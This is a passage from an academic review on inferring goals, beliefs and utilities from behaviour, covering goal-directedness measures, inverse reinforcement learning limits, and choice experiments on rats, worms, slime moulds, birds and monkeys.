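| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Most of these results match what an onlooker would probably say. The method also classed a wall-following walker as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes its behaviour more simply than a desire to avoid walls, which someone might attribute to it.

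For the walk that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used a model in which agents can switch goals. Without switching, the agent score was 92.1, and the device description would have scored better. Unlimited switching would bring back the original problem, because an agent whose goal can change at every step fits any path. They therefore made switches improbable. Neither description fits the random walk well, but the method has no category for "neither", so it gives "device" a probability of 0.92.

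The result also depends on the language used to measure length. In a sufficiently general language, a device can have a planner built in, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the planner's length in bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time needed to compute a description. They note that this could make everything look like an agent if agents' planning time isn't counted, in which case complicated utility functions should carry a heavier penalty.

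McGregor and colleagues doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle, since optimal behaviour has no special feature beyond being deterministic. This is not a serious problem for Orseau and colleagues, because they do not treat "agent" and "device" as two kinds of thing. They accept that every system has both descriptions, and their probability only measures which one makes more sense to a particular observer. They consider a thermostat borderline, for instance, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the huge list of numbers in the network that chose its moves.

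### How much does a goal predict?

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They consider a range of imaginary mice that want the cheese but differ in how reliably they pursue it, and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is one that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves, minus the same quantity for random guessing:

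0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Changing the zero or unit of utility doesn't change the score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental.

MacDermott and colleagues tested what happens when the goal is unknown. They computed the best policies for a walker on a small grid, where wind blows it towards a cliff, and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the actual goal fell, because more ways of walking would succeed by accident. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the walker always went to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted its moves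 better than the one its policy was designed to maximize.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that this kind of problem is general. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger. If a second mouse is present, the first may even walk away from the cheese as a bluff. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

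When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, an experimenter can test what it wants by swapping the cheese for another food, moving it, or feeding the mouse beforehand. Each test can rule out some goals, though no experiment can separate every possible goal. A finding that the mouse wants food, and not cheese in particular, is therefore relative to the goals the experimenter compared. It isn't empty, because it could have turned out false.

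A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids towards a goal square. It chose fewer optimal moves on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Someone who knew only these moves might conclude that the model wanted keys as well as the goal square, or that it mistook the key for something useful.

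Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity. They could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's position from it, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If a wrong turn would have been correct on the decoded map, the model more likely had a false belief about the grid than a different goal.

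## Can behaviour tell belief apart from desire?

Arghal and colleagues could attribute a wrong turn to a false belief because they could read a map of the grid from inside the model. Someone who can observe only an animal's choices can't do this. A choice between uncertain options depends on both how likely the animal thinks each outcome is and how much it values that outcome, so different combinations of the two can produce the same choice.

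Suppose a jay chooses in the evening between two bets on the next morning's weather. One pays two seeds if the morning is cold, and the other pays one seed if it is warm. The jay is indifferent between them. Let p be its probability of cold, and assume that two seeds are worth twice as much as one. If a seed is worth the same in both kinds of weather, then

2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3.

But a bird burns more energy in the cold, so a seed might be worth twice as much to it then. In that case

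2 × 2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/5.

In general, if a seed is worth k times as much in the cold, p is 1/(1 + 2k), which can be any number between 0 and 1.

Offering more bets of this kind doesn't help. Write v(cold) and v(warm) for the value of a seed in each kind of weather. A bet that pays m seeds if it is cold and n if it is warm is worth

m × [p·v(cold)] + n × [(1 − p)·v(warm)].

The jay's choices among such bets reveal the ratio of the two products in brackets, here 1 to 2, but not the separate factors. The same problem arises in diagnosis. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask language models for both a diagnosis and a probability of illness before estimating how the models weigh missed illnesses against false alarms.

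### Which prizes keep their value?

Savage's theorem yields a single probability because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage also requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls State Neutrality. This condition only partly justifies the assumption, because a jay that always prefers more seeds to fewer meets it even if the jay cares twice as much about seeds when it is cold.

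In 1963, the statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann gave a simpler derivation of subjective probability by combining bets on uncertain events with lotteries whose chances the agent knows. Their condition is stricter than Savage's. If the jay finds a seed exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of a peanut on warm mornings, it must also do so on cold mornings. But if cold weather doubles the value of both seeds and peanuts, the jay meets this condition and the observer still can't tell a probability of 1/3 from one of 1/5.

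The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities inferred from someone's choices depend on which prize is assumed to have constant utility. In their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in the first of three possible states, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. Someone is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays a dollar in a different state. If a dollar has the same utility in every state, each state has a probability of 1/3. But the same bets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen has the same utility in every state, the first state must be the most probable, because its smaller prize is just as attractive. The probabilities are then about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Each answer is unique given its assumption, but the person's choices don't determine which currency to treat as constant.

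A theorist could avoid the problem by counting "a seed on a cold morning" and "a seed on a warm morning" as different outcomes, but this would add to the impossible acts that Savage's theorem already requires. An experimenter has two better options. The first is to deliver the seeds later, in an aviary kept at a constant temperature, once the bird has recovered from the night. The second uses the economist Jacques Drèze's idea that an agent which can influence the state reveals how much it cares which state it gets. The experimenter promises the jay a seed in the morning whatever the weather, and lets it peck a key that makes a cold morning slightly more likely. If a seed is worth more to the jay in the cold, the promise should make it peck harder; if a seed is worth the same in both kinds of weather, the promise should make no difference. The first method relies on assumptions about the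 bird's recovery and the second on assumptions about its grasp of what the key does, but an experimenter can check these separately.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

So far we have kept the expected utility formula and changed the utilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that we can also change the formula. We can replace each of the jay's probabilities p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. If the jay's probability of cold is 1/3, its degrees of belief are 4 for cold and 7 for warm. These don't obey the laws of probability, since they add up to 11 although certainty is 10. The jay then ranks bets by adding up b·u − u over the states. Two seeds if cold scores 4 × 2 − 2 = 6, and one seed if warm scores 7 × 1 − 1 = 6. This score is always nine times the expected utility, so the jay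 makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* agrees that this example is only a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit, but argues that other alternatives describe a different psychology. Consider a jay that assigns a probability of 0.36 to the feeder being full and maximizes expected utility. A more confident but more cautious jay might have a degree of belief of 0.6 that the feeder is full and 0.8 that it is empty, and square these numbers before using them as weights. Since 0.6² is 0.36 and 0.8² is 0.64, the two birds make the same choices whenever the outcome depends on whether the feeder is full, even though the first is fairly sure that it is empty and the second is fairly hopeful but dislikes risk.

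Someone who thinks that probabilities merely summarize preferences will see no difference between these birds, or between the jay with a probability of 1/3 and the jay with 1/5. A realist will think the differences are real, but no representation theorem can settle which description is correct. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that such a theorem shows only that we can represent an agent as having certain degrees of belief, not that it actually has them.

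### Karla's prospects

Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person but nothing about what she thinks or means. They hoped the interpreter could infer her preferences from her behaviour, and then use a representation theorem from decision theory to work out her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem would let the interpreter do this.

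Lewis and Davidson relied on Jeffrey's theory, whose axioms are comparatively undemanding. Suppose that tomorrow Karla's employer will promote her, dismiss her or leave her where she is. Here are two descriptions of her state of mind:

| Event | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Dismissal | 0.4 | −5 | 0.2 | −10 |
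| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

In each row, probability times utility is the same in both descriptions. Karla also ranks every piece of news she could get in the same order on both. For example, the news that she will keep her job is worth 2/0.6, or about 3.3, on the first description and 2/0.8, or 2.5, on the second. On both, this is worse than news of a promotion and better than news that nothing will change. But on the first description Karla thinks dismissal is twice as likely as promotion, and on the second, half as likely.

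Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider several ways of strengthening the theory to remove this ambiguity:

- Savage's stronger axioms yield a unique probability but require preferences about impossible acts. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the number of acts that must have the same outcome in every state to two. Even so, one such act would have to turn out the same for Karla whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.
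- Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning that white wine will come with dinner if it is chicken to learning that beer will come with dinner if it is beef. These preferences would settle her probabilities, but no choice reveals them. Offering her chicken with wine or beef with beer is a different question.
- Joyce adds facts about which of two things Karla is more confident of. This assumes what the interpreter was trying to find out.

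They conclude that each theorem either fails to settle what Karla believes, applies to no ordinary person, or needs information that the interpreter can't get. They call the prospects for a successful theorem bleak, but they have not proved that every future one must fail. They also assume that there is a fact about whether Karla thinks promotion or dismissal more likely. Dennett could accept both descriptions and deny that there is any such fact. The argument is less of a problem for a neuroscientist who hopes to find beliefs in the brain, because it concerns only the attempt to derive beliefs from preferences.

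### A bad planner with good goals, or the reverse

A mistake in planning can also look like an unusual desire. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's *reward function*, the score it is trying to maximize, from its behaviour. Many of these methods assume that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning that its probability of taking an action is proportional to the exponential of that action's value. If a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, the inferred value of going towards the cheese is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than that of going away. Because the assumption allows only for random mistakes, a chess player who loses her queen to the same trap in every game will be inferred to want to lose it.

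To allow for errors of any kind, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is the reward function and the other is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and ask which combinations of planner and reward would produce it. For a mouse that always runs to the cheese, the candidates include these:

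| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best route | Cheese is good |
| Runs to the cheese whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
| Takes whichever move pays most at once | 1 for each move this mouse would make, 0 for others |
| Takes whichever move pays least at once | −1 for each move this mouse would make, 0 for others |
| Finds the worst route | Cheese is bad |

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Watching the mouse therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

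People usually respond to this kind of result by preferring the simplest explanation, as Orseau and colleagues did when they compared agents with devices. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Any pair that fits the mouse's behaviour contains enough information to generate its policy. With a few more instructions, a program can turn that policy into the second, third or fourth pair in the table, so these pairs are never much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the first pair produces the last pair, and this also takes very few instructions. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it.

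This weakens the reply to the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. In the maze example, the trivial utility function took 50 bits because its description listed all twenty moves. Written in a general programming language, the function could instead reward "each move that the shortest route to this square requires", which takes only a few more bits than the 14 needed to specify the target. A preference for short descriptions still favours the target, but only slightly.

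Armstrong and Mindermann also think that for real people the sensible explanation is much longer than the trivial ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planning would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The trivial pairs need none of this, since under them nothing a person does counts as a mistake. This claim about length is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality. They prove the rest of their result, assuming a programming language in which the conversions from one pair to another are short.

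Telling belief apart from desire matters a great deal in practice for a machine that tries to help someone by learning what she wants. The machine's loss is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Do people escape these results?

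None of these arguments applies only to animals or machines. Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for human policies, and Karla is human. So nobody can use these results to deny that a worm has utilities while assuming that people do.

Saying what one wants is also behaviour, so a planner that makes someone pursue the opposite of her goals could also make her misreport them. Yet we routinely judge what other people want and where they have gone wrong, and our judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what a person is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, we judge that someone who burns her hand on a pan and shouts has made a mistake, because we assume that people don't want burns.

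These assumptions vary somewhat from person to person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's problem in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. But we usually interpret one another successfully, partly because we have similar bodies and upbringings. We can extend some of the assumptions to a jay, which also gets hungry and avoids injury. They are harder to apply to a worm, and harder still to a machine, unless its designers wrote its goal and planning method as separate parts that we can look up.

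### Changing the information

Experimenters need a more limited assumption, that a certain intervention changes only what an animal can know, or only what a reward is worth to it. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson based two criteria for intentional action on this idea. They call an action intentional if it depends on a belief that the action brings about some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for the belief by changing the connection between action and outcome while keeping the outcome's value fixed, and for the desire by changing the value while keeping the connection fixed.

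Even running towards food can fail the first test. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast. A chick could reach the bowl only by walking away from it, since the bowl then caught up from behind. The chicks kept chasing it. Heyes and Dickinson took this as evidence that a chick's approach to food does not depend on a belief about what approaching achieves. But the chicks may have had such a belief and kept it because walking towards things brings them closer everywhere else. If so, the experiment shows that the belief barely responds to evidence.

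Rats do better. After learning to press a lever for rewards, they press less if the experimenter also delivers rewards without a press, so that pressing no longer makes a reward more likely. The reward is the same as before, and only its connection with the lever has changed.

Results like this show that something in the animal responds to evidence as a belief should, but not how strong the belief was. Suppose the jay has learned that a red lamp is three times as likely to come on before a cold morning as before a warm one. By Bayes' rule, seeing the lamp multiplies the odds of cold by three. On one account, the jay values seeds equally in both kinds of weather, and its probability of cold rises from 1/3 to 3/5. On another, it values seeds twice as much in the cold, and its probability rises from 1/5 to 3/7. On either account, the jay will be indifferent between two seeds if it is cold and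 three if it is warm, since 3/5 × 2 = 2/5 × 3 and 3/7 × 4 = 4/7 × 3.

### Changing the reward

The evidence behind the second criterion comes from outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter lowers the value of a reward and then tests whether the animal still works for it. Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the standard version in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made one kind of pellet repellent by letting the rats eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

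The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they had earned pressed less than the others. They couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty, because no pellets arrived. General sickness or fear of the box can't explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill after eating pellets they knew from that box.

This result is evidence about whether an animal stores belief and desire separately. Suppose that pressing yields a pellet with probability 0.4 and a pellet is worth 10. The kind of learner Spurrett describes, which stores a single value for each action, will have stored about 4 for pressing. If nausea lowers the pellet's value to −5, the stored 4 doesn't change until the animal presses again and gets a pellet. An animal that has stored the probability and the value separately can multiply them again, get −2 and stop at once. The rats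 behaved more like the second animal. One contributor to the online discussion *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* suggests that this separation might be useful because new evidence then requires changing only half of what the agent has stored.

In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the test more specific by giving each rat two actions. Pressing a lever earned one food and pulling a chain earned another. After the rats learned to dislike one food, they favoured the action that had earned the other. A general loss of appetite would not produce this preference.

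Rats do not always pass the devaluation test. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500, which went on pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Lever pressing can therefore meet the desire criterion early in training and fail it later, so it would be a mistake to credit rats with beliefs and desires about levers at every stage of training.

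Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found that desires, too, depend on learning. In one experiment, rats became ill after eating a food they had worked for, yet kept working for it until they had tasted it again. In another, Balleine trained rats to press for food when they were not hungry and then tested them when they were. Hunger increased their pressing only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. A rat's need for food can therefore change before the value that guides its actions does. Similarly, seeds may do the jay more good in the cold, but it might not choose accordingly until it has eaten them on a cold day.

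These results do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. A rat's policy includes what it will do after an injection, so the results also fit a planner that ignores rewards. The experiments depend on an added assumption, that nausea changes how much the rat values the pellets and not what it believes the lever does. The rats also refuse the pellets when no lever is present, which independently supports this assumption.

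### One belief, several tasks

If an animal has a probability of cold, it should use that probability whatever the prize. We can test this by offering the jay bets on the weather with sips of water as prizes. Suppose cold doubles the value of seeds, because they provide energy, but doesn't change the value of water. Then the jay's probability of cold is 1/5, and it should be indifferent between four sips if it is cold and one if it is warm. If instead its probability is 1/3 and the weather doesn't affect the value of seeds or water, it should be indifferent between two sips if it is cold and one if it is warm. The two accounts predict the same choices for every bet in seeds, but different choices for these bets in water.

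If the jay accepts odds of two to one for seeds, for water and for time with a mate, the simplest conclusion is that its probability is 1/3. Someone could maintain instead that it is 1/5 and that cold weather exactly doubles the value of everything. Testing more prizes would not refute this, but we would need some reason to believe that cold affects food, water and company equally. If the ratios differ, either the value of some prizes depends on the weather or no single probability guides all the bird's choices. To decide between these, we would have to measure separately how the weather affects its appetite for each prize.

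### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

In many natural tasks, an animal acts continuously, so researchers cannot isolate single bets. In 2020, Zhengwei Wu, Paul Schrater, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues published inverse rational control, a method for such cases. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows how its surroundings work, and so attributes odd behaviour to odd rewards. Inverse rational control drops that assumption and estimates both the agent's rewards and its possibly mistaken model of the task.

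In the foraging task, food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and coloured lights give unreliable hints about which box contains some. The forager can wait, travel to the other box or press a button to open the one in front of it. The observer considers a family of possible foragers that differ in how quickly they believe food appears and disappears, how reliable they think the lights are, and how much they dislike travelling and pressing the button. A computer works out the best policy for each forager, given its beliefs and dislikes. The observer then picks the forager whose policy makes the recorded movements and button presses most probable.

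A forager's beliefs can be separated from its dislike of travel here because they affect different parts of its behaviour. Suppose a forager rarely visits the far box. If it thinks food appears slowly, it should also wait a long time between presses at the near box. If it merely dislikes travelling, it should press the near button as often as ever. Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated foragers with mistaken models of the task, and recovered both the models and the rewards they had built in. This is a fair test of the calculation because the right answer is known only for simulated foragers.

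The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the forager does the best it can given its beliefs and rewards. If a real animal plans badly, the method will infer the wrong beliefs or rewards to account for its behaviour. For example, a monkey that tends to forget what it saw in a box could look like one with a perfect memory that believes food comes and goes quickly.

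## Do animals choose as if they maximize a utility?

Inverse rational control assumes that a forager does the best it can, given its beliefs and rewards. Economists can test part of this assumption without guessing at the rewards. They vary how much of one good an animal must give up to get more of another, and check whether any utility function could account for its choices. Some function would always fit if utility could depend on anything at all, so they assume that utility depends only on how much of each good the animal gets, and that the animal prefers more to less.

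### Two shopping trips

Economists call this check the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, explain it with an example about buying apples and oranges. Suppose a woman has $8 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

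Tuesday's basket would have cost her $7 on Monday. She could have bought it and had a dollar left for another apple, so she apparently likes Monday's basket better. But Monday's basket would also have cost $7 on Tuesday, so she apparently likes Tuesday's basket better than Monday's. No utility function that rises with the number of apples and oranges fits both choices. The choices would not have conflicted if she had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday, since each basket would have cost $10 on the other day.

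Choices can also conflict across a chain of several baskets. GARP requires that if a chain of choices ranks basket X at least as high as basket Y, the shopper never buys Y when X would have cost less. A set of choices passes this test exactly when some utility function of the required kind fits it.

### A worm's budget

Katzen and colleagues applied the test to the microscopic nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They clamped each worm by its middle at the boundary between two streams of liquid and left its head free to swing from one to the other. One stream carried *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow more slowly. Electrodes recorded each contraction, or "pump", of the worm's throat.

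The worm's pumps play the role of money. If a stream contains twice as many bacteria, each pump brings in twice as much food, so the price per bacterium is halved. Nobody has to impose a budget, because the worm can't use the same pump in both streams.

The experiment tested 203 worms at seven ratios of food density, and each worm fed for 12 minutes. About half had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods. In both groups, worms made a larger share of their pumps in *Comamonas* when it was denser relative to the other food. They preferred *Comamonas* at equal densities, but made most of their pumps in the other food when *Comamonas* was very dilute.

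Katzen and colleagues found no violations of GARP in either group's average consumption at the seven price ratios. To check whether sampling error could have hidden a violation, they simulated 100 million sets of averages from the margins of error around the real ones. None contained a violation.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each worm met only one price ratio. Katzen and colleagues did this on purpose, since a worm that has fed at one price may be less hungry at the next. But violating GARP takes at least two choices, so no individual worm could have failed. A group's average can also be consistent when its members are not. Suppose a second shopper buys 6 apples and 1 orange on Monday, and 1 apple and 6 oranges on Tuesday. Averaging her baskets with the inconsistent shopper's gives 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday, which are the baskets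 that passed.

The seven price ratios also made the test easy. Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass it 87% of the time. Random choices would pass a test with a standard set of eleven budgets, often used with people, only 6% of the time. The researchers did not test worms on the eleven budgets, but predicted their choices from a curve fitted to the seven ratios and estimated that those choices would pass at least 98% of the time.

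That prediction depends on a proof by Katzen and colleagues that an animal can't violate GARP if the share it spends on a food never falls as that food becomes relatively cheaper. The inconsistent shopper didn't meet this condition, because she spent $6 of her $8 on apples when they cost $2 each but only $2 when they cost $1 each.

A worm could satisfy GARP without comparing baskets. The worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both streams, so their preference came from how long their heads stayed in each. Katzen and colleagues suggest that some smell-sensing neurons cut a head swing short when the food gets worse, while others extend it when the food gets better. If these effects grow stronger as the difference between the streams increases, the worm will satisfy GARP.

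### What the fitted utility can and cannot tell us

The worms' average choices closely fit a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (β·Hᵖ + (1 − β)·Mᵖ)^(1/p),

where H and M are the amounts of *Comamonas* and *Bacillus simplex*, β is the weight on *Comamonas*, and p here is an exponent, not a probability. If p is 1, the worm should accept one food for the other at a fixed rate and spend every pump on the better bargain. At lower values, each extra bit of a food adds less than the last, so a mixture can be best. A day's experience with both foods raised β and p.

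It is not clear what the worms would be maximizing. If they were maximizing total food, or *Comamonas* alone, they should have spent all their pumps in one stream, but they usually ate some of each. A simple calculation of how fast each food lets a worm grow also fails to predict the mixtures. Perhaps the worms benefit from variety, or keep sampling the other stream in case it improves. Katzen and colleagues also consider the possibility that a worm can't stop its head from swinging into the worse stream.

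They also looked for utility in the nervous system by recording from AWC, one of twelve pairs of neurons that sense food. AWC responded when the worm went from the better food to the worse one, but its activity did not track the fitted utility or any other measure of value they tried. The other food-sensing neurons might together carry such a signal, but so far the experiment supports only the claim that the worms, as a group, choose as if they maximize a utility.

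The experiment does not measure subjective probabilities, because each stream was certain to deliver its food. For the same reason, the fitted utility represents only the worm's order of preference, and does not determine which gambles over food the worm ought to accept.

### Rankings, and options that should not matter

Most tests on animals are simpler than GARP. Experimenters offer options two at a time and check whether the preferences form a ranking. With three options the test is lenient, since coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking 75% of the time. A study of male fruit flies, which Katzen and colleagues cite, was much stricter because it compared females from ten inbred strains, which make 45 pairs. The males' preferences formed a single ranking of the strains, which coin tosses would produce only about once in ten million tries.

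Honey bees, however, showed intransitive preferences in a 1994 study by Sharoni Shafir, who offered them artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. (Katzen and colleagues list bees among animals with transitive choices, but they cite Shafir's work for this.) The preferences of *C. elegans* between pairs of attractive smells are generally transitive, with what Katzen and colleagues call a considerable number of exceptions.

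Another test adds a third option. If each option has a fixed utility, an animal that prefers a peanut to a seed should still prefer the peanut to the seed when a berry is also available. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman ran both tests on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without neurons, in a study published in 2011. The mould avoids light, so they offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its preferences formed a consistent ranking. But when the researchers added a third, inferior food, the mould's preference for one of the original foods became stronger.

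Rufous hummingbirds also fail the second test. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly gave them artificial flowers whose nectar differed in volume and sweetness, and found that adding a third kind of flower could change the birds' preference between the other two. In worms, a third smell usually makes no difference, though again there are many exceptions. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are immune to the effect in some situations, and notes that people often show it.

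An animal can show this effect if it compares options feature by feature instead of giving each one a value of its own. Suppose a hummingbird compares flowers in pairs on nectar volume and sweetness, and gives a flower one point for each comparison it wins. Flower A has more nectar and flower B is sweeter, so they tie at one point each and the bird is indifferent between them. Now add flower C, which has the least nectar of the three and is less sweet than B but sweeter than A. B gets one point against A and two against C, for a total of three. A gets one point against each of the others, both for volume, for a total of two. The bird now prefers B to A, although neither flower has changed.

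Comparisons of this kind may be common because organisms often sense differences better than absolute amounts. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which slime moulds could connect two foods by a short or a long route. They chose the short one, and their choices depended on the ratio between the lengths, not the absolute difference. The review also reports that slime moulds consistently pick the better of two options that differ only in one respect, such as the concentration of food. The inconsistencies in Latty and Beekman's experiment appeared when the mould had to trade food against darkness.

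### Allais's pattern in people and rats

None of these tests involves probabilities, so even an animal that passed them all might not maximize *expected* utility. For that it must also satisfy the independence axiom, which people often violate. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version of Allais's problem with two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Most common answer |
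|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 4,000 with probability 0.8 | safer (80%) |
| Second choice | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 4,000 with probability 0.2 | riskier (65%) |

The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. This can't change which option has the higher expected utility, so no utilities fit both common answers, as with the four feeders.

Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices by proposing that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to probabilities just short of certainty. Suppose someone gives a certain prize its full weight of 1, but treats 0.8 as if it were 0.6, 0.25 as 0.29 and 0.2 as 0.26. If 4,000 has a utility of 10 and 3,000 a utility of 8, the safer option scores higher in the first choice, by 8 to 6. In the second, the riskier option scores higher, with 0.26 × 10, or 2.6, against 0.29 × 8, or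 about 2.3.

The economists Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Don MacDonald tested rats on choices of this form in 1985 and found the same pattern. The pattern is harder to interpret in rats because they have to learn the probabilities by trying the options. Suppose a rat values the smaller reward at 0.75 of the larger one, and has learned three of the probabilities correctly but believes the 0.8 to be 0.7. It will prefer the certain reward in the first choice, since 0.75 is more than 0.7. In the second choice it will prefer the riskier option, since 0.25 × 0.75 is less than 0.2. This rat shows Allais's pattern even though it maximizes expected utility, because it is wrong about one probability.

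### Monkeys and juice

Experiments on rhesus monkeys reduce this problem by displaying the probabilities and giving the animals months of practice. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues trained four monkeys on more than 10,000 choices each (*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, 2021). Symbols on a screen showed the amount and probability of juice for each option.

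The researchers first checked that the monkeys could rank amounts of juice. Since a monkey does not always make the same choice twice, they counted it as preferring whichever option it chose more than half the time. The monkeys' preferences were transitive in all 141 sets of three amounts. In 125 of those sets, the monkeys also chose the best amount over the worst at least as reliably as they chose the better amount in either of the other two pairs.

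To test continuity, the researchers offered a choice between a middling reward and a gamble on a better or a worse one. In one test, a monkey could have 0.25 ml of juice for certain or gamble on getting 0.5 ml or nothing. As the probability of the larger drink rose, the monkey went from usually refusing the gamble to usually taking it. For every set of rewards, there was a probability at which the preference switched. When the researchers increased the certain drink to 0.35 ml, the switch came at a higher probability. This is von Neumann's method of measuring utility, and it worked on all four animals.

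However, the rewards were all modest amounts of juice. People doubt that continuity holds when one outcome is death, and the monkeys faced no comparable outcome. Their utilities also changed over a session. The crossing points fell by between 0.02 and 0.10 on average, which means the monkeys became more willing to gamble, perhaps because they had drunk more.

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, later looked for a matching signal in the amygdala, a brain region involved in judging rewards. They showed two monkeys symbols for the probability and then the size of a coming drink. When a monkey was indifferent between two combinations in a separate choice task, neurons responded equally to both. The monkeys had no choice to make during these recordings, so the activity was not just preparation for a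 movement. This is better evidence for a realist claim about utility than the worm's AWC neuron provides, but it is still a correlation.

### Where the monkeys break the independence axiom

In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) then tested the independence axiom, which people violate. They gave three monkeys 36 tests each. Every test had two pairs of options, with drinks of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml. In half of the tests, the second pair differed from the first only in a part that both options shared, as in the feeder example. In the other half, the researchers made the second pair by multiplying both options' probabilities of a drink by the same fraction, as Kahneman and Tversky did.

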